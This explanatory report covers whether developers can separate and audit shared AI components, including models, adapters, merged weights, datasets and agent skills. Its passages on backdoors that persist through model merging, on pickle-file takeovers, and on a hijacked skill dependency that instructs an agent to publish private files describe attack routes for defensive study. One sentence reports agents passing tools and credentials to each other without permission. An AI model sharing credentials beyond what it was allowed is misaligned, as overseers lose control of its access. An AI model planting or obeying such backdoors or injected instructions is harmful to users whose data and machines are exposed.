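# Can developers separate and audit the components that AI systems share?

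## What AI systems share, and what it means to separate or audit them

An AI system is software that combines one or more trained models with the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window, a content filter or web access. Developers seldom make all of these parts themselves. A company that sells a chatbot usually starts with a model that another company trained, adds data from several sources, and runs the result on rented servers. A *component* is any part of an AI system that another system can also use, such as a model, a dataset, a set of instructions, a stored intermediate result, a tool or a password.

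Sharing components saves a lot of money, but it also spreads faults. When a widely used component turns out to be defective or unlawful, developers who depend on it may want to separate their systems from it. Customers or regulators may want an audit, a formal review of whether a system meets a given standard. How far separation or auditing is possible depends largely on the type of component.

### Shared code in ordinary software

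Programmers have long shared code in packages. Suppose one programmer publishes a package with a single subroutine that converts dates from American to European order. The package has a name and a version number, so another programmer can ask for version 2.1 and get exactly that code. It also has a boundary, where the program using it passes in a date and gets a date back. If version 2.1 contains a mistake, a programmer can find the faulty line, compare it with version 2.2, and switch versions without changing the rest of the program.

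Outsiders can check such a package too. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes how "reproducible builds" make this possible using hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. An outsider compiles the published source code under the same conditions as the publisher and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the publisher's package, and a mismatch reveals tampering.

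Packages use other packages, so a system can have *transitive dependencies*, which are components it uses only because another of its components uses them. In March 2016 the author of left-pad, a JavaScript package with a single eight-line function, withdrew it from the public registry, and software builds failed for many developers who did not know they depended on it. AI systems have the same problem. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects that AI developers use in production and found 4,664 direct dependencies, which led to 11,508 packages. For every line of code in the 48 projects, nearly four more came from packages further down the chain. The researchers chose the projects themselves, so the figures illustrate the scale and do not estimate what a typical company runs. They also count only code and leave out models, which are a harder problem.

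### What changes when the shared part is learned

A *model* is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, numbers that set how strongly each of its internal nodes acts on others. An algorithm sets the weights during *training* by showing the model examples and adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, in which people write the instructions by hand. A large language model can convert dates as well as the package can, but its file contains no line of code that converts dates.

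The first and most expensive stage of training produces a *base model*, from which developers make other models. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Most developers therefore make a *derivative model* from somebody else's base model.

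*Fine-tuning*, the most direct way to adapt a base model, continues its training on a smaller and more specific dataset and can change every weight. An *adapter* is a smaller alternative: a set of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour and that its maker can distribute separately. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the best-known kind. For example, one table of weights in the base model, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The method freezes W and trains two thin tables beside it, B (4,096 rows by 8 columns) and A (8 rows by 4,096 columns), and the adapted model computes with W + BA. The two thin tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer than W. The reduction is larger if the tables are thinner or if the developer adapts only some parts of the model; for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method can cut the number of trainable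 parameters by a factor of 10,000. An adapter depends on its base model because BA is a correction to one particular W, and its effect on any other base model is unpredictable.

*Merging* combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, without further training. In the simplest case, each weight of the new model is the average of the corresponding weights in its parents. The merged model is often useful. The usual explanation, given in the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), is that models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to lie in the same "basin", a region of possible weight settings where errors stay low, so the settings between them also work. Running the merged model takes no more computation than running one of its parents. An ensemble, by contrast, keeps the models separate, runs each of them and combines their answers, so an operator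 can switch one off. A merged file has no section that belongs to one parent, so removing a parent means redoing the calculation, which requires having kept the other parents or the exact recipe.

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, and that the technique works even when the teacher's weights are secret. Much of a student's behaviour can therefore come from its teacher even though none of the teacher's weights were copied.

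An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act as well as answer. An *agent skill* is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. In the common format, documented in Agent Skills, a skill is a folder with a text file of instructions. The agent at first reads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches, it opens the full instructions and follows them, running the scripts if necessary. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, devised the format. It announced in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* that it had published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. The same folder now works in products from different companies.

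### Artefacts that people can read, and artefacts that they cannot

Cesarano and Monperrus divide all these objects into two classes. *Symbolic artefacts*, such as training scripts, prompt templates and configuration files, specify behaviour in explicit logic, and a person can work out what they do by inspecting them. *Trained artefacts* hold their behaviour in learned numbers. They include base models, adapters, merged models, distilled models and versions compressed to save memory. Reading a trained artefact does not show what it does. A program can subtract one model's weights from another's and print billions of differences, but an inspector cannot tell from them whether the second model has learned a new language or a hidden instruction to leak passwords.

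Text that a model has to interpret is less clearly separate from the model. Anyone can read a skill, but what an agent does with the instructions depends on its trained model. Cesarano and Monperrus themselves point out that a prompt template contains unstated assumptions about the underlying model.

The contents of a trained artefact are difficult to separate because of a problem that Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) named *entanglement* in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They drew on their experience with prediction systems at Google. If an engineer changes one of the input signals that a system uses to make predictions, the weights on all the others may change. The researchers called this the CACE principle: "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

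Suppose a model predicts house prices, in thousands, as 2 × floor area + 10 × number of rooms, and every house has one room per 25 square metres. If an engineer removes the number of rooms and retrains the model, the weight on floor area rises from 2 to 2.4, because 10 × number of rooms equals 0.4 × floor area. The predictions stay the same because floor area still carries the information that the number of rooms provided. In other cases, the rest of the model may turn out to depend on an input that looked independent.

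Sculley and colleagues considered keeping models separate and combining their outputs in an ensemble, but found a problem with that too. Ensembles often work because their members make different mistakes. Improving one member can make the whole ensemble less accurate if its remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the others. The examples come from systems far smaller than a modern language model, and the principle does not establish how strongly any two abilities of a large model depend on each other. It does mean that anyone who claims to have removed one ability without affecting others needs to show evidence.

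### Four gaps in the tools

Package management tools are designed for readable, repeatable artefacts. Cesarano and Monperrus identify four places where those tools fail for AI systems. They argue for these gaps using known incidents and constructed scenarios, and measure only the number of packages and lines of code in the reference set.

Their *verifiability* gap concerns whether an outsider can confirm that a model is what its producer claims. Reproducible builds do not help, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines give different weights. Computers round as they add, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, and chips do not always add in the same order. These differences grow over millions of training steps. An auditor who repeats the training will therefore get a hash that does not match, whether or not an attacker planted a backdoor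 during training. Their proposal is to check repeatable steps, such as data preparation and compression, by hash and to reserve special evidence for the training step.

*Versioning* fails because components depend on each other in ways that no file records. An adapter needs the exact base model it was trained for, yet no package manager enforces the match. The problem is worst when a company rents access to a model over the internet and the provider replaces the model without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, while customers had no older version to return to. The drop shows that the product had changed while its name stayed the same, though one narrow task cannot show that the model had become worse in general.

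The third gap is *observability*. Ordinary programs tend to crash when a part does not fit, whereas AI systems go on producing plausible text. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company's question-answering system gets worse in the same two weeks that engineers rebuild the document index, tighten a filter and edit the model's instructions. Response times and error rates look normal. Unless the company recorded which component versions produced each answer, it cannot tell which change caused the decline, and may not notice it until users complain.

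The most serious example concerns the last of these, *traceability*. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could list what to withdraw, because no software connected the dataset to the models, or those models to their derivatives. The missing record of which models, data and components a system was made from is called its *lineage*. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components with their versions and sources, supplies part of this record, but according to Cesarano and Monperrus, current proposals describe single artefacts without recording how they derive from one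 another.

### Four tests

Separation and audit each cover two abilities. A developer separating systems may need to isolate one of them or purge a component from it. An auditor may need to attribute something to its source or verify a claim.

| Test | Definition | A system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Run a system without influence from others | from that point on, nothing that happens in another system changes its behaviour |
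| Purge | Remove a component and its effects | it then behaves like a system that never had the component |
| Attribute | Trace behaviour or origin to a source | evidence singles out the component behind an answer, or the model from which it descends |
| Verify | Check a claim about one system | an outsider can confirm or refute the claim without taking the developer's word |

Isolating a system does not remove what it has already learned, and deleting a file does not purge it if its effects remain in the weights.

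Suppose a bank and a pharmacy chain each build a chatbot on the same base model, whose weights anyone can download. The bank leaves the base weights unchanged and adds an adapter trained on its letters to customers. The pharmacy fine-tunes all the weights on patient leaflets. Both chatbots later give the same wrong answer about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol.

Each company runs its own copy on its own servers, so a change to one chatbot cannot affect the other. Both pass the test of isolation, but they still share the error. To attribute it, an engineer can put the same question to the unmodified base model. If the base model gives the same wrong answer, the error very probably entered there, although this does not identify the web pages it was learned from. Even if the base model's developer finds and deletes those pages, the weights will not change. To purge the error, the developer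 must retrain the model without the pages or find another way to remove their effects, and both companies must then rebuild on the result. The bank could purge its own adapter in a minute, however, because the base weights never changed.

Similarly, an auditor can use hashes to verify some claims about a shared model but not others. The bank says that it runs the published base model with only its adapter added, and an auditor with access to the servers can confirm this by comparing hashes. The base model's developer says that the training data contained no private medical records, but an auditor can't check that claim by hashing the finished weights.

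If the two companies instead rented the model from its developer over the internet, they would also lose their isolation, because one update by the developer could change both chatbots at once.

### Three routes by which components travel

In the example, both companies knowingly chose to share a base model. Developers share most adapters, merged models and skills in the same way, and doing so tends to leave records, such as a download, a licence or a line in a configuration file. Auditors can look for these records, though they may be incomplete or false.

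Data and infrastructure can also carry influence between systems without anyone noticing. Sculley and colleagues described *undeclared consumers*, systems that use another model's output as input without the knowledge of that model's engineers, who can then break the second system by improving the first. They also described hidden feedback loops between systems with no technical connection. For example, two investment firms may each run a model that predicts share prices. A bug in one firm's model alters its trades, the trades move the market, and the other firm's model responds. Shared infrastructure can carry influence more directly. Early in 2026, attackers got into the build process of LiteLLM, a library that many applications use to call AI models, and published a release that stole login credentials from its users' machines. Cesarano and Monperrus use this case to show how one compromised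 shared component can affect data pipelines, training and live services at once. Since nobody decided on this kind of sharing, there may be no record of it, and researchers often have to show by experiment that it occurs.

Agents can start sharing on their own. In 2026, agents at OpenAI passed tools and credentials to one another without permission. Evidence of this kind of sharing comes from logs and post-incident investigations, and it covers only what the operator recorded.

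A component can reach AI systems by more than one route. The makers of Stable Diffusion chose the LAION-5B dataset directly, while people who later fine-tuned Stable Diffusion inherited the dataset through their choice of base model.

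## Fine-tuned and merged models on public repositories

The largest public collection of models is on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model, download one, or publish a modified version of somebody else's. It held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). A repository is a folder of files with its own web page. It normally contains the model's weights and a configuration file, and often a *model card*, in which the uploader describes the model.

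Like the bank and the pharmacy chain, a developer who downloads the weights has an isolated copy. Purging a component, tracing a fault or checking a claim is harder, because each usually requires knowing which models the copy descends from.

### Family trees

Someone who uploads a derivative model can name its parent in a metadata field. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these fields to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One tree starts from Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are *quantisations*, copies with the weights rounded to fewer digits to save memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, so the remaining 128 models descend from those two.

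Across the whole site, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child. They also counted 40,922 chains of three models, each containing a fine-tune of a fine-tune, so roughly one fine-tuned model in five is at least two steps from its base. A few chains are nearly 40 generations long. Most people use models much closer to the base, however. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of downloads from 2025, found that models modified two or more times accounted for 7% of downloads.

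Merging makes a model's ancestry harder to trace because a merged model has several parents. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. In their map of some 63,000 models, a single connected group of language models contained almost a third of the total. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on the site could be in one connected network. A defect in one ancestor could then reach models whose developers had never heard of that ancestor.

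### Missing and wrong records

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models and found a parent tag on 29.6% of them, which agrees with the estimate of "fewer than 30%" by Horwitz and colleagues. Some of the rest are base models, which have no parent, so the share of derivatives that lack a record is unknown. Developers fill in the training-data field for only 7.1% of models, so an investigator could not rely on it to find every model trained on a dataset such as LAION-5B.

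The records that do exist may be wrong, because Hugging Face doesn't verify them. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Llama3-V, which turned out in June 2024 to be substantially a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Records may also list a model as its own parent, and the method in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) discards such entries. When a merged model has several parents, the same method keeps only the one with the most downloads. Laufer and colleagues kept the first parent listed when they measured the depth of their trees. Both rules make counting easier, but they can put the same merged model in different families, and either may drop the link an investigator needs to trace a defective parent.

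Documentation also gets thinner from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". In 15% of the parent-child pairs they examined, the licence also changed, mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. For example, the licence of Google's Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, yet many derivatives carry a licence with no such condition. A company that relied on the child's stated licence would not learn about the parent's terms.

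Studies disagree about how many models have a card. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of models, but Horwitz and colleagues report that over 60% have no documentation. The site grew too little between the two studies to explain the difference. The counts of parent tags are more reliable, and they matter most to a regulator who orders a company to delete a model and everything built from it.

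### The arithmetic of adapters and merges

When records are missing, statistical tests on the weights can suggest that two models are related. Whether anyone can separate a merged model into its original components depends on how its maker combined them.

The simple formula for an adapter, W + BA, where B and A are its two thin tables, omits a scaling factor. The adapter's configuration file supplies this factor as two settings: the rank r, which is the number of columns in B, and a number α. In full, the adapted model uses

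W′ = W + (α/r)BA

For example, if α = 64 and r = 32, the correction is twice BA, so someone who used the tables without the configuration file would apply only half the correction. Developers often calculate W′ once and publish only the result, so operators have no separate adapter file to remove.

A merge extends the same idea to several parts. Let θ0 stand for all the weights of the base model and θ1, θ2 and so on for the weights of models fine-tuned from it. The difference τ1 = θ1 − θ0 is the first model's *task vector*, the total change that its fine-tuning made. The merged model is

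θ = θ0 + λ1τ1 + λ2τ2 + …

where each λ sets the strength of one part. With two parents and both strengths at one half, the formula gives the plain average of the parents.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with base values θ0 = (0.5, 0.2). One developer's fine-tuning changes them by τ1 = (0.3, −0.1) and another's by τ2 = (−0.1, 0.4). Merging both at full strength adds (0.2, 0.3) to the base and gives (0.7, 0.5). An investigator who has both the merged model and the base can subtract the base to recover the total change, (0.2, 0.3). But infinitely many pairs of changes have that sum, including (0.5, −0.2) and (−0.3, 0.5), so the investigator cannot work out each developer's change from the merged and base weights alone.

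An investigator who also has the first parent can work out τ1 and subtract it:

(0.2, 0.3) − (0.3, −0.1) = (−0.1, 0.4)

Subtracting the base model and the first parent's task vector from the merged model leaves τ2, the second parent's task vector. Subtracting only the first parent's task vector removes that parent's contribution and leaves the base plus τ2, which is exactly the model the developer would have made without the first parent. This works only if the investigator knows the strength at which the developer added each part, and only if the merge was a plain sum. Some popular methods discard part of each task vector before adding. TIES drops the smallest changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative ones, while DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest.

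Further training after a merge prevents exact recovery. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the merged model and the weights move by another (0.05, −0.1). The total difference from the base is now (0.25, 0.2), and subtracting τ1 leaves (−0.05, 0.3). This is the sum of τ2 and the later change, which can't be separated from the weights alone. If the developer kept a copy from before the extra training, the later change is known, but a purge is still uncertain because the extra training started from a model that already contained τ1 and might have moved the weights differently from another starting point.

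An investigator who has a list of possible parents can estimate how strongly each one was mixed into a merged model, because those few strengths are the only unknowns and each of the model's billions of weights supplies an equation. Almost any two candidates can fit two weights perfectly, even if they are the wrong ones, but wrong candidates leave large errors across half a million weights. Bin Adil and Aamir used this approach on a sample of the weights from merges whose makers had published their recipes. For Monarch-7B, a DARE-based merge of three fine-tunes, the published strengths were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

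The method also scores how likely a model is to be a merge. It measures the error left when the best single parent is used to explain the model, and the score is the fraction of that error that a mixture of parents removes. An exact merge scores close to 1, a merge with later fine-tuning about 0.4, and an ordinary fine-tune about 0.25, because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little. The gap between the last two is narrow, and Monarch-7B, a known merge, scored only 0.219, which Bin Adil and Aamir attribute partly to the noise that DARE introduces. The tool recovered the right strengths for Monarch-7B but classed the result as ambiguous.

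The method gives misleading numbers when the list of candidate ancestors is incomplete. When the researchers left out Monarch-7B, the parent of AlphaMonarch-7B, and supplied more distant ancestors, the method assigned a strength of 0.44 to one grandparent, though nobody had mixed the model in that proportion. These results cover three models and come from the tool's own developers, so they show that recovery is possible under good conditions but don't establish a general error rate.

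### An audit of public adapters

It is easier to check the parts before merging them. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, set out to measure how much a model forgets when a developer merges public adapters into it. They collected six adapters that Hugging Face listed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about eight billion weights. Two turned out to be unsuitable.

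The audit consisted of two checks. The first required the base model named in the adapter's configuration file to match the name of the model under test exactly. For the second, Aharon and colleagues required the adapter's total change to the weights to have a size of more than 1.0. This size is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in (α/r)BA across the whole model. For τ1 in the example above, it is √(0.09 + 0.01), or about 0.32.

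The four adapters that passed both checks were for mathematics (size 16.62), code (1.73), medicine (1.55) and general language tasks (1.07). The researchers say that any threshold from 0.1 to 1.5 would have admitted the same four, but by their figures the general language adapter would fail at 1.5. The two excluded adapters would still be left out at any threshold in that range.

A second "code" adapter failed the size check, with a total change of 0.02. A model behaves almost the same with or without this adapter, so anyone who merged it with three others would effectively be testing a merge of only the other three.

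The base-model check caught the other unsuitable adapter. Its page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed Llama 3, an earlier model with the same architecture. The size check could not have excluded this adapter, because its change measured about 46, far above the threshold. A test of behaviour also missed the problem. The researchers ran the model with and without each adapter on ten short prompts and compared the next-word predictions. The near-empty adapter stood out because the top prediction never changed. The Llama 3 adapter changed the predictions by an amount within the range of the four good adapters, because the two base models are similar enough that the output stayed fluent.

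The only check that worked was a comparison of two names. It worked because whoever made the configuration file had recorded the base correctly, but an uploader can type the wrong name. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no package manager enforces this match, and in this case nothing acted on the information in the file.

Aharon and colleagues then measured the damage by merging different sets of adapters at full strength and testing each merged model on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

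| Adapters merged into Llama 3.1 | Problems solved | Difference from the four good adapters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | +9.2 |
| The four good adapters | 61.5% | 0 |
| The four, plus the near-empty adapter | 61.2% | −0.3 |
| The four, plus the Llama 3 adapter | 38.1% | −23.4 |
| The four, plus both unsuitable adapters | 36.7% | −24.8 |
| Mathematics and general language, plus both unsuitable adapters | 49.1% | −12.4 |

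The headline figure of 12.4 points comes from the last row, which shows the four adapters the researchers had before the audit. That set had the two unsuitable adapters in place of the good ones for code and medicine. The researchers attribute essentially all of the difference to the adapter made for Llama 3, and the near-zero effect of the other unsuitable adapter supports this. But the swap also removed two good adapters, so 12.4 points is the difference between two particular sets. Adding the Llama 3 adapter on its own lowered the score by 23.4 points. The paper's text gives 22.2 for the same comparison, apparently because it uses the 60.3% that the four good adapters scored in an earlier run.

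The experiment shows that one adapter caused the damage and that checking its declared base would have kept it out. It does not show how much of the damage came from using the wrong base, because Aharon and colleagues report no test of the adapter on Llama 3, the base it was made for. The change it makes is nearly three times as large as that of the largest good adapter, so it might have harmed performance in mathematics on Llama 3 too.

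Even the four good adapters lowered the score from 70.7% to 60.3% in the main experiment when merged at full strength. Halving all the strengths brought it back to 70.5%. Without the audit, the same full-strength merge appeared to lower the score by more than 20 points, and a researcher comparing merging methods could easily have blamed the method for damage caused by one unsuitable adapter.

To find out how common such adapters are, the researchers sampled 80 from Hugging Face search results, 40 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 40 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Only six passed, all for Llama. Of the other 74, 18 would not load, and most of the rest named a different base model, often an earlier version of Mistral, on which they may work well. The 7.5% pass rate therefore estimates how often an adapter would pass if a developer searched for a model by name and took whatever came up.

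### Hidden behaviour that survives a merge

An adapter can pass both checks and still contain a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. Ordinary tests tend to miss it because, as *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) explains, the model performs as expected on inputs without the trigger. A merge can carry a backdoor into a new model because the parent's task vector, which the developer adds, includes the changes that produce it.

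*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) tested two known attacks, each aimed at one task, and measured how often their triggers also worked on other tasks. Even in individual models, before merging, the average success rate on these other tasks was 55.58% for the first attack and 39.97% for the second. Merging raised the rates to 69.64% and 59.01%. A developer who tests a suspicious parent model only on the task it was made for could therefore miss much of the trigger's effect.

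Backdoors are hard to remove from merged models because useful and harmful changes share the same weights. Subtracting a parent's whole task vector would remove the backdoor from a plain merge, but it would also remove the skill the developer wanted from that parent, and the developer would first have to know which parent introduced the backdoor. An earlier defence, IBVS, tries to suppress only the harmful part. When it was used against the first attack, the trigger still worked 64.18% of the time on the target task, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by about 21%.

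*From Parameters to Feature Space* introduces LFPM, the best defence in the comparison. LFPM applies the arithmetic to *features*, the intermediate values that a model computes, instead of to the weights. The paper reports that LFPM weakens the backdoors while preserving ordinary accuracy, both for fully fine-tuned models and for adapters. However, LFPM's developers ran the tests themselves, against attacks they knew about. The results also don't show that LFPM removes every backdoor, because the tests can't cover triggers that nobody has found.

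### Flawed models in other people's software

A model file can be dangerous even if the model's learned behaviour is harmless. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can store commands as well as numbers, and a program that opens such a file may run the commands immediately. An attacker can use this to take over the computer of anyone who loads the model. This is simpler to fix than a backdoor, because a developer can save the same weights in a safer format, such as Safetensors.

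*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines what happens to such models after a security scanner flags them. The study started with 16,977 flagged models on Hugging Face, listed in a public database run by the security company Protect AI. Besides loading flaws, the list covers hidden changes to a model's structure and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use. But of the 289 flagged models whose use in code the researchers studied most closely, 237 had loading flaws and none had a backdoor.

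No existing database records where a flagged model has gone, so the researchers combined several.

| Place | Source of the data | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Exact searches for model names on GitHub, a site where programmers share code | 3,757 flagged models, in 5,040 code repositories |
| Software packages | Packages published from those repositories | 68 flagged models, linked to 185 packages |
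| Derivative models | Parent tags on Hugging Face | 136 flagged models, with 419 fine-tuned children |
| Applications | Code of Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts | 657 flagged models, in 1,239 applications |

Despite a warning about its pickle file, one small model that classifies the sentiment of text turned up in all four places. Nguyen and colleagues found its name in 449 code repositories and 82 web applications, and five of the repositories had published ready-to-run packages that included it. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models. Four of these used Safetensors and the rest kept the older file type, and most of the 24 had never been scanned.

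Each source covers only part of this path. The security database identifies the flawed file but does not list the programs that load it. A GitHub search finds the model's name in code but misses a derivative published under a new name. Parent tags would connect the derivative to the original if the uploader filled them in. A company that installs a finished package sees its name and version but may not know that it contains a model. For that company the model is a transitive dependency, like left-pad in 2016, but no tool warns the company about the flaw. Programmers who use ordinary packages can run an audit command that checks everything they have installed against a list of known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models.

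The study also examined how programs load flagged models. In 553 places, the code loaded a model by a method that that model's particular flaw could exploit, with the safeguard either missing or turned off. None of the common loading patterns the study extracted included a check of the model's origin or hash.

These numbers measure exposure rather than successful attacks. The researchers searched for model names in code without running it, so some of the references may never load anything. The most frequently mentioned model was a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for automated tests. But the search missed programs that assemble a model's name while running, and it covered only public code. The evidence for inheritance is also weaker than the number of derivatives suggests. Only 43 of the 419 derivatives were flagged themselves. The others may have dropped the unsafe file, or the scanner may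 not have reached them. Replacing the original file would not remove it from the derivatives, because each is a separate copy that its own uploader would have to fix.

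## Skills that AI agents reuse from public registries

Agent skills are the shared AI components most like ordinary subroutines. People can read them, and deleting a skill's folder stops an agent from using it, because the skill never changed the model's weights. It is harder to find everything a skill relies on and every copy of it.

### Dependencies written in prose

A skill's main file, SKILL.md, starts with *front matter*, a short block of labelled fields such as the name and description. The agent reads this block first, and reads the prose instructions below it only if a task requires them.

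An ordinary package lists the packages it needs in a *manifest*, a file with a fixed layout that other programs can read. The skill format has no standard list like this. According to *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026), it requires only a name and a description, and leaves scripts to document or fetch whatever else they need. An author can write "install axios, then follow the check-updates skill" in the middle of a paragraph, and a program that looks for manifests will miss it. Searching for package names will find axios, a JavaScript package, but the program must also tell an instruction to install axios from an example or a troubleshooting tip.

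Skills also lack the clear boundary of a subroutine that takes a date and returns a date. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that skills have no formal contract specifying what they need before they run or what side effects they have, even though they run with all the agent's credentials.

### Recovering the missing list

In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an analyser to recover these dependencies and ran it on 1,434,046 skills. These were 87.4% of the listings on 6 June 2026 in SkillsMP, a registry that indexes public skill files on GitHub.

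The analyser collects every possible sign of a dependency from the front matter, prose and code. It counts an installation command as a dependency without further checks. It counts a package name in running text only if a public registry holds a package with exactly that name and the surrounding words suggest that the skill needs it. For a reference to another skill, it compares the repository and file path as well as the name. It records doubtful cases as notes outside the results. It then repeats the process on each skill it has found, keeping a list of those already visited to avoid a loop when two skills refer to each other.

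To test the analyser, two researchers independently marked the dependencies in 500 skills and settled their few disagreements by discussion. The analyser found 98% of the 1,586 dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were real. The language model DeepSeek-v4-pro, given the same task, found 55%, and 48% of those it reported were real. Five tools that write bills of materials for ordinary software could not look for skills or outside services. The most thorough of these tools found 66% of the packages, and most of what it reported was wrong. In a second test, on 100 skills with dependencies three to five levels deep, the analyser found 93% of the dependencies.

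The researchers selected test skills with plenty of dependencies, about three each. In the full collection, the analyser found no dependencies for nearly two-thirds of the skills, so the share of false reports may be higher there than in the test.

### Names and inherited packages

Almost every skill has a name and a description, but only 20.12% include a version and 1.40% have a field that could list dependencies. Yet 36.60% directly use another skill, a software package or an outside service.

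Names are a poor substitute for the missing records, because 58.73% of skills share a name with at least one other skill. For 99.31% of the shared names, the skills' contents differ, so an auditor who knows only that a faulty skill has one of these names cannot tell which file to examine. These figures do not measure how often agents load the wrong skill or how many publishers chose a name to deceive. Two people could easily choose the name "code-review" independently for skills that review code.

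Jia and colleagues also found that skills inherit most of their packages from other skills, with inherited shares of 71.87% for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and 73.33% for PyPI, its Python counterpart. These are percentages of exposures, where an exposure is one skill paired with one package it could bring in. For example, if skill A names two packages and skill B names none but uses A, each skill has two exposures. Only B's two are inherited, so the inherited share is 50%.

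A few skills with very large dependency graphs therefore account for much of the total. One of them, windows-95-web-designer, lists three other skills and no packages, but those three lead to 1,754 packages. The median skill gains no packages through reuse. Among skills with any dependency, 22.42% gain packages only through other skills, and this percentage is a better guide than the total to how many authors and reviewers face the problem. Neither the total nor the percentage shows that an agent installs the packages, because the researchers also counted optional dependencies.

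### A dependency three levels deep

One chain in the data begins with a skill called activator-authoring-cli, which uses a second skill, check-updates. The second skill uses an *MCP server* that gives agents access to GitHub repositories. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through a common protocol.

Suppose a reviewer at a company has to approve the skill activator-authoring-cli. Its file never names the GitHub service, so the reviewer can read every line without learning that the skill leads the agent to call that service. A manifest scanner also finds nothing, because there is no manifest. When an employee later uses the skill, the agent opens check-updates, follows its instructions and calls the service with whatever access the employee has given the agent.

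Jia and colleagues do not claim that check-updates is harmful. But if somebody took over its repository and added a line telling the agent to publish private files, the text and hash of activator-authoring-cli would stay the same. To catch the change, the reviewer would have to follow the reference to check-updates and review it again whenever it changed. The damage would also depend on the agent's settings. Xiong and Zhang (2026) note in *After the Party* that the same skill text can have different powers on different systems.

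To see how often risks enter this way, Jia and colleagues searched for six kinds of suspicious text, such as commands that download and run remote code. For each kind, between 60% and 78% of the affected skills had the text only in a dependency. For remote code, this was true of 3,888 out of 6,097 affected skills. Those 6,097 skills make up only about 0.4% of the collection, and the matches are not confirmed risks, since a harmless installer may also download and run code.

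The share is much lower for skills that security companies had publicly reported as malicious. These affected 194 skills in the collection, and 26 of those (13.40%) inherited the problem only through dependencies. Someone reading only the top file would have missed those 26, but the result doesn't support the idea that most malicious skills are hidden below the first level.

Some skills also refer to each other in loops. Of the skills with dependencies, 30.41% lead into at least one loop, and one group contains 140 skills about Bitcoin custody that refer to one another. Removing one skill from such a group may require editing the others, because their instructions would still send the agent to the missing skill.

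### Copies that lose their source

Many developers copy a skill's folder into their own repository without referring to the original. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, have complained that a skill copied this way loses the record of its original repository, path and version.

Suppose Ana publishes a skill that turns bank statements into spreadsheets. Ben copies it, renames it and adds a paragraph. Ana then discovers that one command uploads the statements to a public address, and she fixes it. Ben's copy still contains the old command and doesn't mention Ana's repository. Searching for the name or hash of Ana's skill won't find the copy, because Ben's edits changed both. If a registry removes Ana's original, Ben's version stays available.

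In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a tool to find such copies. They first presented it in March 2026 as SkillClone. The tool compares the front matter, prose and code of two skills separately and combines the results into one score, which helps when somebody has rewritten only one part. In one pair, the second skill's author had moved all 26 blocks of code out of the main file and replaced the instructions with links, so comparing the code found nothing in common, but the front matter still named the first skill's author.

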